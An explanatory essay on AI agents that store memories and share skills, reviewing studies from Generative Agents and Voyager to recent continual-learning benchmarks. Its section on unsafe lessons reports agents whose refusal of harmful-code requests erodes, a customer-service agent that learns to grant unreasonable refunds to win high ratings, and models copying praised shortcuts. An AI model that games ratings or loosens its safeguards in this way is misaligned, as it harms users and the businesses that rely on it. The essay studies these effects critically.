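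Riedl and Weidmann found contrary evidence when they applied their method to an older set of 65,840 answers from 1,621 people, who received an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't reply. On average, people with this advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. But the gains came almost entirely from following the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it. When the researchers accounted for which questions were chosen, the advantage over the better of people alone and the AI alone held up in two sentiment-judgment tasks but not in a logical reasoning task.

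The contrast suggests that being able to reply matters, although the two datasets also differ in their tasks and AI systems. The AI had knowledge from training, the person had their own, and the conversation let the person draw out and check what the AI could offer. The people seem to have done most of the adapting. Riedl and Weidmann found no sign that particular people and questions combined in unpredictable ways, which they would expect to see if each partner were adjusting to the other. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are far behind the models of late 2026. A person can add little to a model that gets nearly all such questions right alone, so a new test would need problems that are still hard for both.

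## Agents that keep memories and pass on skills

People get better at working with an AI partly because they remember what worked last time. An agent whose weights stay fixed can do something similar only if it stores memories, as many agents now do. These memories clearly let agents recall facts, but it is less clear whether they let agents build up abilities they didn't start with.

### From one episode to the next

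Suppose an agent books business trips, and an airline's website rejects its dates until it writes the month as a word. A typical memory system would handle this in five steps:

1. The software records the episode, including the failed attempts and the error messages.
2. A model, often the one that did the task, condenses the record into a note: "On this airline's site, write the month as a word."
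3. When a new booking comes in, the software searches for notes that resemble the task and adds the best matches to the context.
4. The agent follows the note, and the booking goes through at the first attempt.
5. If several agents share the store, one that has never visited the site can use the note too.

Memory designs vary. The agents in the naming game kept only a list of their last few encounters. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reads its whole memory at the start of each simulated day, and every night it adds, updates or merges items. The system in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrieves only the most relevant items. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, and the system saves lessons from both failures and successes.

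Engineers decide when an agent writes notes, how it searches them and who else can read them, but not which notes accumulate or what the agent does as a result. Their choices still matter a great deal. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two agents had to develop a shared code over 200 rounds, and a random guess had a 25 per cent chance of being right. In the last 50 rounds, pairs that could use a board in their environment were right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for pairs that kept a codebook.

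Nobody planned the airline note, but it isn't interaction-emergent, because the agent learned it from a website without a user or another agent. A lesson drawn from users' reactions or another agent's notes could be interaction-emergent.

### Smallville and Minecraft

*Generative Agents* (2023) placed 25 characters, all running on ChatGPT, in a simulated village called Smallville. The software stored everything a character observed as short sentences. It then chose which ones to add to the context by calculating

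score = recency + importance + relevance,

with each term scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recency fell by 0.5 per cent for every game hour since the software had last retrieved the memory. The model itself rated importance from 1 to 10, and relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. Two or three times a day, the characters also wrote "reflections", which were general conclusions from recent events.

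At the start, only Sam knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew she was planning a Valentine's Day party. Two game days later, 8 of the 25 characters knew about Sam and 13 knew about the party. The researchers confirmed this by finding the conversation in which each character had heard the news. The number of pairs who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of 300 possible pairs. Five of the 12 characters Isabella had invited came to the party.

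The researchers had given Isabella the idea of a party, and they had given another character, Maria, a crush on the man Maria later invited. They hadn't specified who would hear the news or who would come, so the spread of the news fits the definition of interaction-emergence. But the villagers only passed on facts and gained no new ability. Their memories were also patchy. Tom wasn't sure there would be a party, but remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there.

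The agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored skills instead of events. It ran on GPT-4 and played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. It revised each program using error messages and feedback from the game until a second copy of GPT-4 judged the task complete. The agent then saved the program in a library with a description of what it did. For each new task, the software retrieved the five most relevant programs, and the agent could combine them into longer ones. Without the library, the agent's progress tended to level off.

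The researchers then put the agent, with no possessions, in a new world and gave it three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks. They also tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, with and without Voyager's library.

| System | Successful attempts | Average rounds of prompting, by task |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 12 of 12 | 18 to 21 |
| Voyager without its library | 11 of 12 | 26 to 36 |
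| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 of 12 | 30 to 39 |
| AutoGPT alone | 0 of 12 | None succeeded |

The library mainly saved Voyager time, since Voyager could solve nearly all the tasks without it. AutoGPT could solve none of them alone, so the library added to what it could do. But AutoGPT also ran on GPT-4, the model that had written the library's programs, so the library may have preserved what GPT-4 could already do after enough attempts. That is still a gain in capability if capability means doing a task reliably.

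### Whether experience improves current agents

Agents with memories often outperform agents without them, but the size of the gain depends on whether the tasks are new. Ouyang and colleagues gave agents a stream of different tasks on websites and never told them the correct answers. Their memory system raised the success rate from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7 to 46.3 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A different system, which stored only successful routines, slightly lowered Claude's success rate, to 40.8 per cent.

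Gains on repeated tasks look larger but are harder to interpret. *XferAgent* (2026) reports that agents worked through the same 165 questions three times and had solved 56, 68 and then 75 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent for an agent without memory. But these totals count every question solved so far, and the agent without memory had only one attempt. If it had a 52 per cent chance on every question, and its attempts were independent, three attempts would solve

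1 − 0.48³ = 0.89

of the questions. Uneven difficulty would lower this figure, but extra attempts alone might explain the whole rise. The fairer comparison is the first pass, where the gain was only four points.

The type of feedback also matters. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that makes memory systems, had agents attempt 97 customer-service tasks for a bank four times each. With memory, Mistral Large did 1.6 times as well as without it when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as well when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. These corrections gave agents the answers to tasks they would attempt again, but having the answers in memory was often not enough. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 39.7 per cent of its attempts with corrections, up from 24.8 per cent without memory.

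*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of transfer to new tasks. Five agents each worked through series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. In one condition the agents kept their files and conversation history throughout a series, and in the other they started every problem afresh. The researchers scored the final solution to each problem, and also averaged the score of the best solution available at each moment over the 30 minutes.

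| Agent | Final score when starting afresh (out of 100) | Effect of experience on average score over the 30 minutes | Effect of experience on final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experienced agents found good solutions sooner, but the others mostly caught up. The average lead was 24 points after a quarter of the time and 1.2 points at the end. Once the researchers controlled for the timing and quality of the first working solution, no agent still had an advantage. Experience therefore gave agents a better start but didn't generally make them better at improving a solution. Most of these comparisons use a single pair of runs, so small differences between agents mean little.

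Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the notes matters. In one series, agents started each problem with no history apart from any notes they were given. These were notes from earlier problems in the series, notes from an unrelated series or none. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated notes improved final results about as much as the relevant ones. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general reminders about how to work, which an engineer could have written at the start.

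Other tests suggest that agents are better at storing experience than at using it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving earlier experience in the context worked better than dedicated memory systems. In *SkillsBench* (2026), instructions that people had written for a type of task raised success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points, while instructions that agents wrote for themselves lowered success rates by 8 to 12 points. But *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that those agents wrote their instructions after seeing the task and used them immediately, so they had no chance to improve them. Agents also have trouble finding the right skill. According to *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents that searched a collection of 34,000 skills did little better than agents without any skills, unless the collection included skills that people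 had prepared for the test tasks.

### Sharing what one agent has learned

Notes are text, so a different model can read them. *EpiCon* (2026) reports average gains of 3.2 points over 11 benchmarks when one model used experience that another had collected, and 4.2 points when the experience came from an agent with different software. The second system could then add its own experience, which helped the first. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), a memory built from one user's tasks brought moderate gains on another user's. In *XferAgent*, average accuracy on 60 new questions rose from 40 to 55 per cent as the number of agents sharing experience grew from two to eight. More agents presumably also recorded more experience, so a single agent with as much practice might have done as well.

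*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) isolates the effect of sharing more directly. Each agent needed a value that only its partner had, and both could read and write in a common store. With GPT-5.4 mini, pairs succeeded in 16 of 50 runs. None succeeded when each agent had a private store that worked the same way. Agents kept using the private store, though their partner's value could never appear there. Even with the common store, agents had to keep checking, because they all first looked when it was still empty and the partner's value typically arrived one step later. With Claude Sonnet 5, most partners never wrote anything. The shared store was necessary for success, but as in the puzzle with Alice and Bob, it supplied missing information and may not have created a new ability.

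### Lessons that make agents less safe

A lesson that helps an agent with one kind of task can hurt it on others. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a repair rule that improved results when agents retrieved it only for the right kind of task, but worsened them when agents retrieved it for every task. Qin and colleagues found that their agents sometimes stuck with an approach that had worked on an earlier problem and did worse as a result. Upgrading the model doesn't necessarily help. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that a stronger model can lose more facts than a weaker one when it takes over a memory that it has to keep rewriting.

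An agent can become less safe even when it saves only lessons about doing its task well. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this "misevolution". They had an agent running on Qwen3-Coder solve ordinary programming problems and save strategies over three rounds. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code beforehand, but only 54.4 per cent with the saved strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references only, it refused 66.9 per cent. The content of the strategies might have made the agent less cautious, or any long context about programming might have had the same effect. A test with unrelated notes of the same length, like those Qin and colleagues used, could distinguish these explanations.

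In another experiment, a customer-service agent served simulated users for 100 rounds. Its behaviour on test questions was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. According to the logs, it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. Nobody had written that rule, and it came from the agent's exchange with a user, so this is a plausible case of interaction-emergence, though it rests on a single simulation.

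The same researchers gave seven models handwritten histories in which a questionable shortcut had always earned praise. Several leading models took the shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases, and none did so without the history. This test measures how models respond to a misleading record, but not how often agents would create one themselves.

Tools can carry risks from one task to another in much the same way. Shao and colleagues first gave agents a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, for which they might build a reusable tool. The next task was similar but potentially dangerous, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 56 to 76 per cent. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool itself was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool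 carelessly. To tell how much reuse contributed, one would need to know how often agents make the same mistakes when they write a new tool for the second task.

The largest relative fall in refusals came from an automatic method that rearranged an agent's workflow to make it better at programming. Refusals of harmful requests dropped from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The new workflow looked innocent, since it only made three separate attempts and picked the best. But the selection step tended to prefer detailed answers to cautious ones. If it always chose an answer over a refusal, and the attempts were independent, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did:

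0.363³ = 0.048.

That is close to the observed 5.6 per cent, so pooling may explain nearly all of the decline.

### Cooperation across generations

Memories can also outlive the agents that wrote them. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents played a game in which the recipient got two units for every unit a donor gave up. No two agents met twice, so a donor couldn't expect the recipient to return the favour. But donors saw how generous the recipient had been in the previous round, and how generous the recipient's partner in that round had been before that. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own versions and joined them for the next game. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs per model.

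Only groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative on average. GPT-4o agents grew more cautious, and several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved for a while before cooperation collapsed. Two of the five Claude runs also failed. First-generation agents gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of their resources in those two runs, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity. That is plausible, but even if initial generosity made no difference, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the two least generous runs were the two that failed.

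The experimenters designed the selection process and the way strategies were passed on, but they didn't specify generosity. Runs with the same model still ended at very different levels of generosity, so a run's history seems to matter. It is less clear that agents were learning from successful predecessors. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The trend could therefore come largely from how each model tends to rewrite advice. Vallinder and Hughes suggest testing this by placing new agents in a population that stays the same.

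When donors could also spend some of their own resources to take resources away from a recipient, Claude groups became richer, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent and became poorer. These models are now old, and each group contained only one model. Mailboxes and signatures also spread from one agent to the next on OpenAI's message board, but no experimenter chose which agents would pass on their ideas.

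### Words that outlast the text they were written in

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) removed almost everything except the shared store. They ran three agents on two combinations of models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Google, with the instruction "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!" The agents started each of 100 cycles with no memory of the previous one. They could leave each other messages and files, but the software gradually scrambled the text and deleted it after about 16 cycles. Text lasted longer only if an agent read it and wrote it out again, which had to happen at least six times for a word to survive an entire run.

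Agents in all ten runs wrote stories and invented worlds, and they developed different ways of storing them. Some groups kept adding to a few long files whose older parts decayed. Others wrote new files each cycle and read them in the next. Two groups created hundreds of files with descriptive names and often did not reopen them, so the list of names served as a memory. All the groups came to use cycle numbers in file names, probably because the prompt told them the current cycle number.

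To find words that had lasted, Jones and Hauert looked for unusual terms that agents used at least ten times over 20 or more cycles, with no gap longer than ten cycles. They excluded terms that occurred in more than one run, since these might be words the models tend to use anyway. Among the remaining terms, some invented names lasted almost a whole run. They also compared the order of passages in each run with 100 random shuffles. In all ten runs, themes recurred in a more structured way than in the shuffled versions, even across gaps longer than the lifetime of a file.

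The vocabulary is the better evidence, because shuffling is a weak null model here. Agents that filled in the same template every cycle would also produce more structure than a random order. Jones and Hauert acknowledge that they didn't compare different rates of decay, so they can't tell whether decay made the agents keep rewriting. Running one agent alone with the same store would also help. Since every agent starts each cycle with a blank memory, reading its own old notes is much like reading another agent's. If a single agent kept using its invented names for 100 cycles, their persistence would be due to the store, not to interaction between agents.

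### AI Village and Emergence World

AI Village has run for much longer than any of these experiments. By June 2026, its agents had worked in four-hour sessions for 435 days, according to Shaastra. Once, when the agents were testing a video game they had built together, one running on GPT struggled to get past a level. Another, running on DeepSeek, put itself in charge and demanded status updates every 30 seconds.

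This looks like a division of labour that arose from the situation, but DeepSeek might behave like that in any team. One test would be to restore the village to the previous day, delete the taskmaster's notes and see whether it took charge again, but nobody can do this with a single village that acts on the real internet. The project also can't show that memory made its agents more capable over time. Its agents and goals both changed, so an improvement could come from better models or easier tasks.

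In May 2026, Emergence AI created Emergence World, a set of five virtual worlds that ran for two weeks with ten agents in each. The agents could hold town hall meetings, use a currency and form governments. Order broke down in four of the five worlds. In one world, the agents turned to crime, set fire to the police station and died out. Deepak Akkil, who built the worlds, told Shaastra that behaviour spread from agent to agent. An agent that was hugged tended to hug others within the next hour, and crimes spread the same way.

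Such cascades may come from imitation, but they could also come from shared circumstances. Agents at the same celebration would hug one another within the same hour even without imitation, and agents that all ran out of money might all start stealing. Because the agents' memories are kept as text, researchers could run a better test. They could delete the hug from the memories of randomly chosen agents immediately after it happened, leave everything else unchanged, and compare how many hugs those agents and the others went on to give.
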